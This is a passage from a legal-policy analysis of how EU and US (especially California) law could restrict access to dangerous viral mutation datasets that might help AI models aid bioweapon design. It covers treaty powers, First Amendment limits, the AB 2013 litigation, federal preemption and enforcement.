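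The process can normally take up to eight months: three for the access body to decide, three for the data holder to deliver the data, and two for the body to make it available. It can take fourteen if the body grants itself and the holder the extensions the regulation allows. Public health agencies can use a faster procedure, but even they may wait two or three months for a decision, whereas in early 2020 laboratories needed data on the new coronavirus within days.

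Article 54 prohibits using the data to develop products or services that may harm people, public health or society, and lists "weaponry" as an example. The maximum fine is the same as under the GDPR. A law on dangerous data could copy this prohibition almost word for word.

However, these controls would largely fail to restrict access to the mutation file. Article 51(1)(d) covers "data on pathogens that impact human health", so the file would probably fall within the system. But Article 60(5) requires holders of non-personal data to provide it through trusted open databases with "unrestricted access for all users". The laboratory would therefore have to publish its dangerous measurements, even though the regulation protects patient records with a permit system and a secure environment. The prohibition in Article 54 would not help much either, because its list of harmful uses applies only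 to data obtained through a permit or an approved request.

The laboratory could ask for special protection if the file contained trade secrets, but Articles 51, 52 and 60 provide no similar protection for a file that is dangerous. Member states can add stricter safeguards for human genetic data, other human molecular data, data from wellness apps and data from biobanks. Pathogen data is not on that list, so a single country would have difficulty adding the missing protection on its own.

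The secure environment has the same gap. Suppose a developer gets a permit to use the hospital company's 50,000 virus sequences and the linked patient records. Before the developer downloads anything, the access body must check that the download contains no personal data. The virus sequences could pass this check once separated from the patient records, and perhaps a model that had memorised nothing about the patients could too. The developer must also publish its results, normally within 18 months. The access body can set specific conditions in the permit, which could prevent a dangerous download, but Article 73 doesn't require it to look for one.

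The European Union has time to fix this. Most of the regulation applies from 26 March 2027, but the chapter on secondary use, including the rules on pathogen data, applies only from 26 March 2029. The rules on human genetic data and clinical trial data follow in March 2031. An EU statute that restricted the mutation file would have to amend Article 60(5). Otherwise, one law would require the laboratory to publish the file and another would forbid it.

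### What the 2026 guidance adds

Experts from several national health agencies have begun to explain, in legally non-binding guidance, how access bodies should apply these rules. *Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (Andacheh, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2026) advises these bodies to consider the foreseeable later uses of the data as well as the declared purpose. If doubts remain after the applicant has supplied more information, the body should take a precautionary approach, and a credible risk that the data will help develop a harmful product can justify refusal.

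Its examples of harmful products concern tobacco, vaping and gambling, and none concerns weapons or pathogens. A tobacco company that wants health data to refine its nicotine products should be refused, even if it describes the project as improving safety. In a borderline case, a company developing ketamine as a treatment for severe depression can receive data, despite the drug's potential for abuse, if the work follows the rules for medicines and has ethical approval.

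By that reasoning, the hospital company's virus model would look acceptable because it has a medical aim. But medicines law still controls ketamine after it goes on sale, through prescriptions and safety monitoring, and no comparable system controls copies of a virus model. Andacheh and colleagues also concentrate on what the applicant, its partners or its corporate group might do. With pathogen data, the greater danger may come from a stranger who gets hold of an honest applicant's model. The guidance needs an example of a trustworthy applicant whose output is still too dangerous to release.

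### Access controls and identity checks

Bloomfield and colleagues propose such controls for pathogen data. They match each of their Biosecurity Data Levels to a form of access and a set of technical safeguards, and each level from BDL-2 up adds to the one below it.

| Level | Form of access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Managed access | Logs, limits on how fast users can download, alerts about unusual behaviour |
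| BDL-2 | Checks on users' identities | Physical security keys, hidden marks that help trace a leak |
| BDL-3 | Approval of each use | A secure research environment, decoy data that reveals intruders, checks on how users type |
| BDL-4 | Screening before access | Facial recognition, monitoring across several institutions |

The mutation file would belong at BDL-3 or BDL-4, so researchers would bring their software to the data and take away only approved results. The main improvement on the European system is that, before releasing anything, reviewers would check for dangerous sequences, laboratory instructions and advice on improving a pathogen, as well as private information. They would also stop users from taking away the parameters of a model trained on the most hazardous data.

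The technology is not ready for all of this. Secure environments such as OpenSAFELY in England already let researchers study millions of health records, but they have not hosted large AI training runs, which need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that Congress should fund a shared platform so that small laboratories can afford to comply. They also concede that hiding data from its users throughout an analysis may be impossible. A secure environment protects thousands of measurements better than a short finding, such as the five mutations from the 2012 bird flu research, which would fit on a scrap of paper.

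Identity checks feature prominently in these proposals. They stop people from obtaining the file under a false name and make leaks easier to trace, but they cannot establish what a real scientist intends to do. The FBI concluded that the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters was a US Army scientist who worked with the bacterium legally. The law should therefore combine identity checks with approval of each project and a review of what leaves the environment.

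Strict checks could also exclude good researchers who lack a well-known employer, especially in poorer countries. The regulator could reduce this by accepting references from public health agencies as well as universities. The checks would also collect personal data about the scientists, such as their faces, typing patterns and working hours. The GDPR would apply to all of this data in Europe, and face images used to identify someone count as special category data.

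### A privacy regulator or a Pathogen Data Board

Someone has to decide who may use the mutation file. A privacy regulator already has investigators, independence from government and the power to impose fines. It probably has no virologists, so it would have to hire some or rely on the applicant's account of the science. In the EU, national regulators could also reach different decisions about the same file, and applicants would learn which was most lenient.

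Bloomfield and colleagues prefer the independent Pathogen Data Board, partly because of problems at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH requires scientists it funds to protect individuals' genetic data, and committees of its own employees decide who else can use it, which can take months. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary or obscure, or appear designed to block research that the agency dislikes. These complaints don't measure how often the committees wrongly refuse access, but they show the problems that can arise when the same agency funds researchers, controls their data and offers little or no chance to appeal.

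The proposed Board would therefore be separate from research funders, and its rules would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. The lead scientist would classify a dataset, and an institutional or regional committee would review that decision within a guaranteed time. The Board itself would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal to an independent body, as companies can with some decisions of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

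This is a better design than the NIH committees, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not specify how long a decision should take or what happens if the committee misses its deadline. For access to the most dangerous data, a missed deadline should not count as approval, but the application could then go straight to the appeal body. A university's own committee also has an interest in approving the university's research, so regional committees would be safer.

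The third gap is that a virologist can appeal a refusal, but nobody has a clear right to appeal a reckless approval. Data subjects complain when a privacy regulator is too generous to a company, whereas the Board would receive no such complaints. The law could give a public health agency, as the nearest substitute for a data subject, the right to appeal on the public's behalf.

The European Health Data Space divides responsibilities sensibly. Its access bodies decide on permits, while supervisory authorities remain responsible for enforcing the GDPR. Similarly, a Board could assess the virology while the privacy regulator protected any patients in the dataset. The EU would do better with a single Board for the most dangerous data than with one in each country, because a leak in one member state would undermine the controls in all the others.

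### Would public safety dilute a fundamental right?

The drafters could put these duties into the GDPR or the CCPA. In the EU, the main objection of principle is that Article 8 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data as an individual right. Privacy regulators exist partly to restrain governments and companies that want to collect more data in the name of security. If the GDPR also required regulators to prevent epidemics, a regulator might tell a chatbot company to keep users' conversations longer and search them for signs of weapons research, a practice it would normally be expected to stop.

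Purpose limitation could weaken too. Funta and Kohlenz note that some scholars regard it as a guarantee of individual autonomy and warn against reducing it to a formality. If regulators could approve new purposes on public safety grounds, companies would soon present other kinds of reuse as safety measures.

Supporters can reply that the right has never been absolute. The GDPR already requires balancing it against other rights, and its stated aims include the free movement of data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add the stronger argument that people who provide data do not expect anyone to use it to harm others, so preventing such harm respects their wishes.

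That argument works well for patients' voices or medical records, but not for the mutation file, because nobody provided personal data to create it. The first reply shows only that privacy law can take account of other interests, not that it should regulate virology. The objection is therefore convincing against adding public safety to the GDPR's general aims, but much weaker against a separate statute, which could use the same methods without changing anyone's privacy rights.

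### Using AI laws instead

Legislators could also add the duties to existing laws on AI. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document their training data and publish a summary of it. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to pose such a risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

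California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. Developers of these models whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model giving expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state.

Unlike the GDPR and the CCPA, both laws address dangerous abilities directly. They suit a company that trains a leading chatbot and can afford to test it. But they regulate developers, not the laboratories that produce the data, and they focus on large general models. The protein models in Maiwald and colleagues' experiment would fall far below both computing thresholds, and a model that only predicts the effects of mutations would probably not count as general-purpose.

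Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier made a related criticism before the AI Act's final text appeared. They argued that a single figure for computing power cannot measure a model's risk to society, and that the act neglects the transfer of models between organisations. The criticism applies especially well to small biological models.

The table compares the laws, assuming that legislators added dangerous datasets to each privacy law but left the rest of its scope unchanged.

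| Law | University laboratory that creates the mutation file | Developer of a small virus model | Developer of a leading general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amended GDPR | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Amended CCPA | Usually exempt | Covered only if it is a large enough business | Covered |
| AI Act's duties for general-purpose models | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered above the computing threshold |
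| Separate statute | Covered | Covered | Covered if it uses restricted data |

A separate statute is the best choice for the mutation file. It can cover the laboratory before the file spreads, and it needs no special rules on how consent or portability applies to a virus. Its drawback is that setting up a new regulator takes time and money. AI laws could support the statute with a small addition. The AI Act already requires most developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from, so legislators could add a duty to declare any restricted dataset and the permit that allowed its use.

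### A permit for the mutation file

Suppose a vaccine company wants to train a model on the file. Under the separate statute, the company would apply to the Board, name the three employees who would do the work, and explain that it wants to choose antibodies to test against the virus. The Board would check the employees' identities and experience, and might ask whether a smaller part of the file would be enough.

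The three employees would train the model inside the secure environment. They could take away a ranked list of antibodies, but not the measurements or the model's parameters. If the company later wanted to use the model on a related virus, it would need approval for the new purpose. The company could appeal if the Board refused, and a public health agency could appeal if the Board agreed too easily.

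The company would probably object that it cannot sell a model it is not allowed to take away. The Board could let the company offer other approved laboratories hosted access to the model, with the same checks on their queries and the outputs they receive. The company would earn less this way than by selling copies, and some companies would decide not to build such a model at all. The law would therefore prevent some useful research, which is a reason to keep the list of restricted datasets short.

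## Finding the legal power to extend the law

A permit system for the laboratory's file of viral mutations is worth drafting only if some legislature has the power to enact it. The European Union can legislate only where its treaties allow, so the new law would need a treaty article that supports it. A US state can legislate on almost any subject, but California's voters and the US Constitution limit what the California legislature can do about data.

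### A treaty article for non-personal data

The GDPR's legal basis is Article 16 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to make rules on the protection and free movement of personal data. The mutation file contains no personal data, so the EU cannot use Article 16 to restrict it. If legislators added viral measurements to the GDPR's special categories, a laboratory could challenge the addition in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice to declare the addition invalid.

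The most plausible alternative is Article 114, which lets the EU harmonise national laws to build its internal market. The EU has already used it for non-personal data, including in the Data Act. Sellner, Nantcha and Molnár-Gábor (2025), in *Processing Electronic Health Data in the European Health Data Space*, explain that a law under Article 114 must remove a real obstacle to trade between member states, and that doing so must be more than an incidental aim. The Court of Justice enforced that condition in 2000, when it annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising. The ban covered advertising on posters and ashtrays, which did not make it easier to trade in those products.

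A law that removes obstacles to trade can also serve other important aims. In 2002 the Court upheld EU rules on the tar content and labelling of cigarettes, and in 2019 it upheld stricter gun rules that the EU had adopted after terrorist attacks. The closest precedent for dangerous data is a 2019 regulation on chemicals that people can use to make explosives. It is based on Article 114, keeps the most dangerous chemicals from most members of the public, and lets businesses keep trading them across the EU.

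Drafters of a pathogen data law would find it harder to point to an obstacle, because they would need to show that national rules conflict or soon will. The Court accepts laws that prevent future obstacles if those obstacles are likely. The Dutch government's demand that Ron Fouchier get an export licence for bird flu research suggests that national rules could diverge. Even so, a total ban on sharing virus data would look much like the ban on tobacco advertising. A permit that approved researchers could use in every member state would look more like a market measure, so it would be easier to justify under Article 114 than a ban.

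Article 168 TFEU, which covers public health, mostly limits the EU to supporting national health policies and, outside a few areas such as the safety of medicines, forbids it to harmonise them. Sellner and colleagues note that legislators cannot use another article to get around this prohibition, but a law that meets the conditions of Article 114 can have health as a crucial aim.

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the "sole responsibility" of the member states. An EU statute therefore could not govern a defence ministry's own virus research, though the ministry's laboratories may hold some of the most dangerous data. The statute could still bind universities and companies. In 2020 the Court of Justice held that a government cannot take a company's duties outside EU law merely by saying that those duties serve national security.

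### How the European Health Data Space combines two powers

The European Health Data Space, the European Union's regulation on access to health records and related data, rests on both Article 16 and Article 114. Recital 1 gives an aim for each: to give patients more control over their records, and to improve the market for the systems that store them. It also mentions preventing future pandemics. According to Sellner and colleagues, legislators can cite two articles only if neither aim is clearly the main one and both articles follow the same legislative procedure.

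A statute on dangerous data could use the same structure if it covered both the hospital company's patient-linked virus sequences and the laboratory's mutation file. Article 16 would support the rules on patients, and Article 114 would support the rest. If the statute covered only the mutation file, or mentioned patients only in passing, Article 114 alone would be safer.

Critics of the health data law mainly worry about how far it intrudes on national health systems, which Article 168(7) reserves to the member states. Sellner and colleagues point out that the law effectively forces governments to digitise and connect their systems, yet only one recital addresses the problem, and it explains little. They doubt that the EU has the power to enact some of the law's provisions, but conclude that the Court's earlier judgments point against a violation. The difficulty would be smaller for the mutation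 file, because restricting a laboratory's data doesn't reorganise a health system.

A dispute over the European Commission's powers matters more. The original proposal would have let the Commission change the list of tasks for national access bodies without new legislation. The Council and the Parliament removed this power, a change Sellner and colleagues welcome as more proportionate. The draft definition of virus-function data needs a similar power, because it lets an expert board choose the virus families. The treaty allows legislators to delegate only non-essential parts of a law, and the Court limits the discretion they can give to EU agencies. The Commission would therefore probably have to adopt the list of families on the board's advice, and the statute would have to set the criteria for choosing them.

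The drafters must also show that member states could not achieve the aim well enough on their own, a requirement called subsidiarity. The Commission supported the health data law with a comprehensive study of how national rules differed. A pathogen data law would need similar work, although the basic argument for acting at EU level is simple, since a file that leaks in one country is available in all of them.

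### Expression and science under the EU Charter

Even a law with a sound basis in the EU treaties must respect the Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 11 protects the freedom to receive and share information, and Article 13 protects scientific research and academic freedom. In a 2020 case about Hungary's restrictions on foreign universities, the Court of Justice treated the freedom to distribute knowledge as part of academic freedom. A virologist who wants to publish the mutation file can rely on both articles.

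Article 52(1) permits limits on these rights if a law sets them out, they leave the essence of the rights intact, and they are proportionate. To judge proportionality, the Court asks whether the limit can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for the benefit.

Preventing an epidemic is clearly a legitimate aim, but it is less certain that restricting the file would help. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered model regained much of its lost ability from measurements of non-viral proteins, so the laboratory would argue that restricting the file achieves too little to justify censorship. In response, the EU could cite a 1998 case about mad cow disease, in which the Court held that EU institutions may act against a health risk before scientists have established how serious it is.

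Choosing a less restrictive measure is largely a matter of drafting. The statute could let the virologists publish their methods and general conclusions but require the table of several thousand measurements to stay in a secure research environment. A court would be much more likely to accept this than a ban on publishing anything about the experiment. The compromise fails when the conclusion is itself dangerous, as with the five bird flu mutations from the 2012 research. The EU would have to censor the scientific article itself to restrict such a finding, and it would need much stronger evidence to do so.

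### What California's voters let the legislature change

California's legislature cannot amend the CCPA as freely as an ordinary statute, because voters approved much of its present text in Proposition 24. Under the state constitution, the legislature can amend a voter-approved law only if voters approve the change or the original measure permits it. Section 25 of Proposition 24 permits amendments by a simple majority of each house if they are "consistent with and further the purpose and intent of this Act". Section 3 describes that purpose as further protecting consumers' rights, "including the constitutional right of privacy".

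An amendment about dangerous personal data would easily pass this test. For example, the legislature could extend the CCPA to voice recordings that businesses use to imitate people, even if the speakers had posted them publicly. That would give consumers more control over information about themselves.

The mutation file is much harder to fit in. Supporters of an amendment could point out that Section 3 mentions consumers' rights in general, and that consumers want safety. The new duties would not take away anyone's privacy rights. California's courts also resolve reasonable doubts in the legislature's favor when they judge such amendments.

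Opponents would answer that an amendment must advance the voters' purpose, not merely leave it unharmed. They could cite *Amwest Surety Insurance Co. v. Wilson* (1995), in which the California Supreme Court applied a similar clause in an initiative on insurance prices. The legislature had exempted one type of insurance from the initiative's price controls, and the court struck down the exemption because it did not further the initiative's purposes. Opponents could add that having to regulate virology would leave a privacy agency with less time and money for privacy.

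The opponents have the better argument. Securing a table of viral measurements doesn't protect any consumer's privacy, and if "consumers' rights" included protection from every danger, the clause would restrict almost nothing. The legislature could declare that its amendment furthers Proposition 24, as it did in AB 1008, but a court would decide for itself whether that was true.

California could avoid the problem by asking voters to approve the amendment or by passing a separate statute. Its courts allow the legislature to pass laws in areas related to an initiative as long as those laws don't change what the voters enacted. The Delete Act, which is separate from the CCPA, already gives the privacy agency duties.

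### Whether data is speech

A separate statute would still have to comply with the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech against state and federal laws. The leading case on data is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Vermont had restricted the use of pharmacy records that showed which drugs each doctor prescribed. Without the doctor's consent, pharmacies could not sell the records for marketing and drug companies could not use them for marketing, but academic researchers could still obtain them.

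The US Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3. It said that the "creation and dissemination of information are speech", and saw a strong argument that the pharmacy records counted as speech. It did not have to decide whether every sale of data is speech, because Vermont had singled out particular speakers and messages. The Court also suggested that Vermont might have had an easier time defending a broader privacy law that allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified cases.

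The mutation file has a good claim to protection, since scientists publish measurements to inform other scientists. A state could reply that a file for training a model is more like a machine part. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that a computer program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but it applied a less demanding test because the law regulated what the program did, not what it expressed. This argument is weaker for the mutation file. The measurements do nothing until someone uses them, and the proposed law would restrict them because of what they reveal.

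### When a rule depends on content

If the file is speech, a court would next ask whether the law depends on its content. Under *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), a rule is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic or message. The draft definition covers measurements of how viruses infect people but not of how they survive in soil, so a court would almost certainly call it content-based.

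Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such rules, which means the government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) observe in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that laws rarely survive this test.

Preventing an epidemic is as compelling an interest as any, but proving that particular data contributes to that danger is difficult. In 2011, when the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children, it rejected studies that showed only a correlation between the games and aggression. The experiments on filtered models are stronger evidence because they show that particular data causes a change in what a model can do. But they measure test scores, and a court would want to know how those scores relate to actual danger.

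The draft definition applies only to new datasets with at least 500 variants. These limits make the law easier to defend because it is narrower than a ban on virology, but a challenger would argue that the law cannot achieve its purpose if it leaves every older dataset on the internet. California's best reply would be that new measurements add something the older data lacks, and it would need experiments to support this.

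### National security cases

Courts have sometimes allowed the US government to restrict dangerous technical information. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, which he had pieced together from public sources and interviews. To stop publication, the government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons even if a private citizen works it out independently.

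In *United States v. Progressive*, a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine from publishing an article, warning that a mistake could lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court ruled on the order.

The case supports the general idea of a dangerous data law, because the Atomic Energy Act defines restricted information by its subject and not by whom it describes. But it is a weak precedent, because it is a temporary ruling by one trial judge about a single article, and eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Blocking a file of viral measurements would also require more assumptions than blocking a description of a bomb, because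 the file might help someone train a model, which in turn might help design a weapon.

Courts deferred more to the government in two later cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign terrorist groups, even on peaceful subjects. It accepted the government's judgment that such help would free resources for violence. But the law covered only help given to those groups or coordinated with them, and left people free to speak independently. The ruling would support a ban on sending the mutation file to such a group, but not a ban on posting it publicly.

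In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or have it banned in the United States. The government feared that China could collect data on 170 million American users. The Court applied an intermediate test because the law depended on who controlled the app, not on what its users said. This reasoning supports laws like the Justice Department's rule on bulk data, which restricts transfers to particular countries, but it gives much less support to a law that singles out a scientific subject.

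These cases would help California less than Congress, because judges defer to the federal government's knowledge of foreign threats and a state has no comparable responsibility for dealing with them. A state permit system would also be a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. A virologist's appeal against a refused permit would therefore have to reach a court soon after the refusal.

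### Rules on publication, access, training and disclosure

A law on dangerous data could restrict several activities, and courts would apply a different test to each. A ban on publishing the data would be the hardest to defend. Restrictions on private sales are also legally risky after *Sorrell*, although a court might be more lenient if the buyer wanted the data only for use by a machine.

Government can control access to data more easily when it owns the data or pays for it. The First Amendment generally doesn't give people a right to obtain information the government holds. A research funder can also require grant holders to keep certain results in a secure environment, as long as the condition applies only to the work it funds. Bloomfield and colleagues include research funders in their proposal. Funding conditions could cover many university laboratories without a publication ban, but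 not companies that pay for their own experiments.

Rules on training are the least settled. A developer could argue that training is a way of creating information, which *Sorrell* protects. A state could answer that it is regulating a computing process and that everyone remains free to read and discuss the measurements. An Illinois judge took roughly this approach in 2021, in a case about Clearview AI's face templates. The judge accepted that making the templates had some constitutional protection, but applied intermediate scrutiny and let the privacy claim continue. A rule against training on the mutation file without a permit would be more likely to survive a court challenge than a ban on publishing it, but would do little to stop someone who could download the file anonymously.

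Disclosure rules raise a different problem, because they force a company to speak. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe two tests for commercial speech that are easier to pass than strict scrutiny. Under the *Central Hudson* test, the law must directly advance a substantial government interest and go no further than necessary. The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient, and lets a government require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not too burdensome.

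The distinction between facts and opinions matters for impact assessments. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, blocked a state law that required online services to report on risks to children. It applied strict scrutiny because it found that the law made businesses give opinions about harmful content. The court added that a duty to report other kinds of risk to the government might be acceptable. A state might therefore still be able to require an assessment of whether a virus file could help someone make a weapon, but it should ask for facts where it can and keep the report confidential.

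| Rule for the mutation file | Likely First Amendment test | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may publish it | Strict scrutiny, with the extra suspicion of prior restraints | Poor for a state, somewhat better for Congress |
| A grant holder must keep it in a secure environment | Lenient, if the condition covers only funded work | Good |
| A company may sell it only to permit holders | Strict scrutiny, or a lesser test if a court sees the file as mainly functional | Uncertain |
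| Nobody may train a model on it without a permit | Unsettled, perhaps intermediate | Fair |
| A developer must state publicly whether it used it | *Central Hudson* or *Zauderer* | Good |
| Its holder must assess how others might misuse it | Depends on how much opinion the law demands | Uncertain |

EU courts would apply the Charter's proportionality test to all six rules, since the EU has no equivalent of these separate tests. They would demand stronger reasons for the harsher rules.

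### California's training data law in court

The case over AB 2013 is the most important current test of a disclosure rule. This California law, which has applied since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data that covers 12 topics. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the topics, which include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and whether the data includes personal information. The law has no size threshold and sets no penalties of its own. According to an analysis for the state Assembly, officials were expected to enforce it through California's general law against unfair competition.

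xAI, the developer of Grok, sued to block the law. It argues that the state is forcing it to speak, that the law is too vague, and that revealing its data sources would amount to taking its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that the summaries are factual descriptions of a product, and that xAI has not identified a trade secret it would have to reveal.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued, for reasons that Sokhansanj and Arnold explain. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people compare AI models on the market. He rejected xAI's claim that the law was really an attempt to root out bias, since that idea came from a supporter's testimony and nothing in the statute requires it. He then chose the *Central Hudson* test over the more lenient *Zauderer* test because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer*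 only to misleading advertising.

xAI lost mainly for lack of detail. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The victory was a narrow one for California, though. Bernal also saw "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) records, and thought it too early to decide whether the law demands more than it needs to.

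xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. Outside groups supported the state, among them Columbia University's Knight Institute, which argued in its brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) that a few large companies control what the public knows about these systems. The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not published a decision, so Bernal's ruling was still the latest. The disclosure duty remains in force, and the trial court has paused its own proceedings until the appeal is over.

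The appeal concerns only whether to suspend the law temporarily, but the court's reasoning could determine how much states can ask about dangerous data. A question such as "Did you train on a dataset from the state's restricted list, and under which permit?" has a factual answer and concerns a product. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to base disclosure rules on questions of this kind and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. A compulsory label saying that a dataset could help cause a pandemic would be much riskier legally. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

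Even if AB 2013 survives, it will do little about the mutation file. It covers only generative systems that developers make available to Californians, so a company that trains a virus model and keeps it private doesn't have to publish anything. A model that only scores mutations may not count as generative.

### Rules that reach other states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against one another's businesses or burden trade too heavily. For example, California could not give permits for the mutation file only to companies based in California.

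A state law that treats in-state and out-of-state sellers alike can be valid even if it has large effects in other states. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise almost all the pork that Californians eat. California could similarly require a permit to sell virus-function data to buyers in the state, wherever the seller is.

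California would have much more trouble regulating a sale between parties in two other states. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit struck down part of a California law that required sellers of art to pay the artist a royalty, because that part applied to sales outside California if the seller lived in the state. *Ross* narrowed the general rule behind that decision, but a state still has little authority over events that happen entirely elsewhere. If a Massachusetts laboratory licensed its mutation file to a developer in Texas, California probably could not intervene. The CCPA avoids the issue by exempting commercial conduct that takes place wholly outside the state.

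These limits would weaken a law on data more than a law on pork, because once a laboratory in another state has lawfully published the file, anyone in California can download it. California's controls on its own laboratories then achieve much less. A federal statute would solve this problem, which is one reason Bloomfield and colleagues address their proposal to Congress.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

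Congress can also override, or preempt, state laws. The federal government has spent a year trying to limit state rules on AI, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes. In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as invalid where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

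None of these measures is a statute. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law. EPIC is right that an executive order cannot cancel a state statute, but lawsuits and lost funding can still put pressure on a state. In May, Colorado replaced its act with a weaker version before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that undress people in pictures.

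Congress has considered broader limits. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In return, the largest developers would have faced federal audits. Your AI Reference (2026), citing a document from Trahan's office, reports that the draft would have overridden AB 2013 and part of AB 1008, the amendment that recognised that AI systems can contain personal information. One critic in Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said it would replace minimum standards set by states with a federal maximum.

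Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act is narrower. According to Broadband Breakfast, one provision would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would leave in place laws that apply generally and rules for companies that use AI. On 19 November Trahan went further, calling for "floor preemption", which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one. Democrats will control the House of Representatives from January 2027, which makes a version friendlier to the states more likely there. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any bill could still be vetoed by an administration that prefers light regulation.

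A federal law could also override the CCPA. House Republicans have proposed a national privacy standard. At a June hearing, supporters called it a sensible extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents said it favoured companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. If Congress passed a standard that replaced state privacy laws, any duties California had added to the CCPA could disappear, whereas a separate statute on pathogen data might survive.

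For the mutation file, the wording of a preemption law would matter as much as its aim. The June draft would have blocked a California rule against training on the file without a permit, because that rule would directly regulate AI development. The FRONTIER Act might not block that rule, but it might block a requirement that developers declare which restricted datasets they used, if a court counted that requirement as risk transparency. Neither bill would probably block a rule on how laboratories store and share new virus measurements, because it would regulate the people who produce the data rather than AI developers. If that rule also stopped laboratories from publishing, it would face the hardest First Amendment test.

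## Enforcing rules on data that can be copied

Suppose an employee copies the laboratory's file of viral mutations and gives it to a developer who has no permit. The regulator can order the developer to delete the file, but cannot know how many other copies exist. It therefore needs ways to detect misuse when a developer assembles a training set, during training, and after the model is finished.

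### Why data is hard to police

Hausenloy and colleagues list properties that make data hard to control. One person can use a dataset without leaving any less of it for others. Anyone can copy it perfectly at almost no cost, and once it is online, its owner cannot easily keep others from using it. It is also easy to hide, because it fits on a small drive and people can encrypt it or send it through covert channels. Machines increasingly generate data too, so a developer may not need to get it from anyone. The mutation file would be especially hard to control, because its several thousand measurements would fit in an email attachment.

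Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, accepts that data is hard to police but argues that its use in large-scale training is not hard to police, because such training needs a lot of computing power, which governments can detect, measure and withhold. Singhal concedes that monitoring computing power shows only that someone trained a model, not which data they used, and would therefore combine it with tests for particular datasets. National authorities, not the developer, would deal with any breach.

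This reply works for the largest general models but not for small specialised ones, which Singhal notes can match the larger models with the right data. O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their language models in about five days on 128 chips, using about one three-hundredth of the AI Act's computation threshold for presuming systemic risk. When they tried to restore a filtered model's hazardous knowledge, each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips. A regulator could not distinguish a job that small from the ordinary work of a university or cloud company.

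### Markers hidden in data

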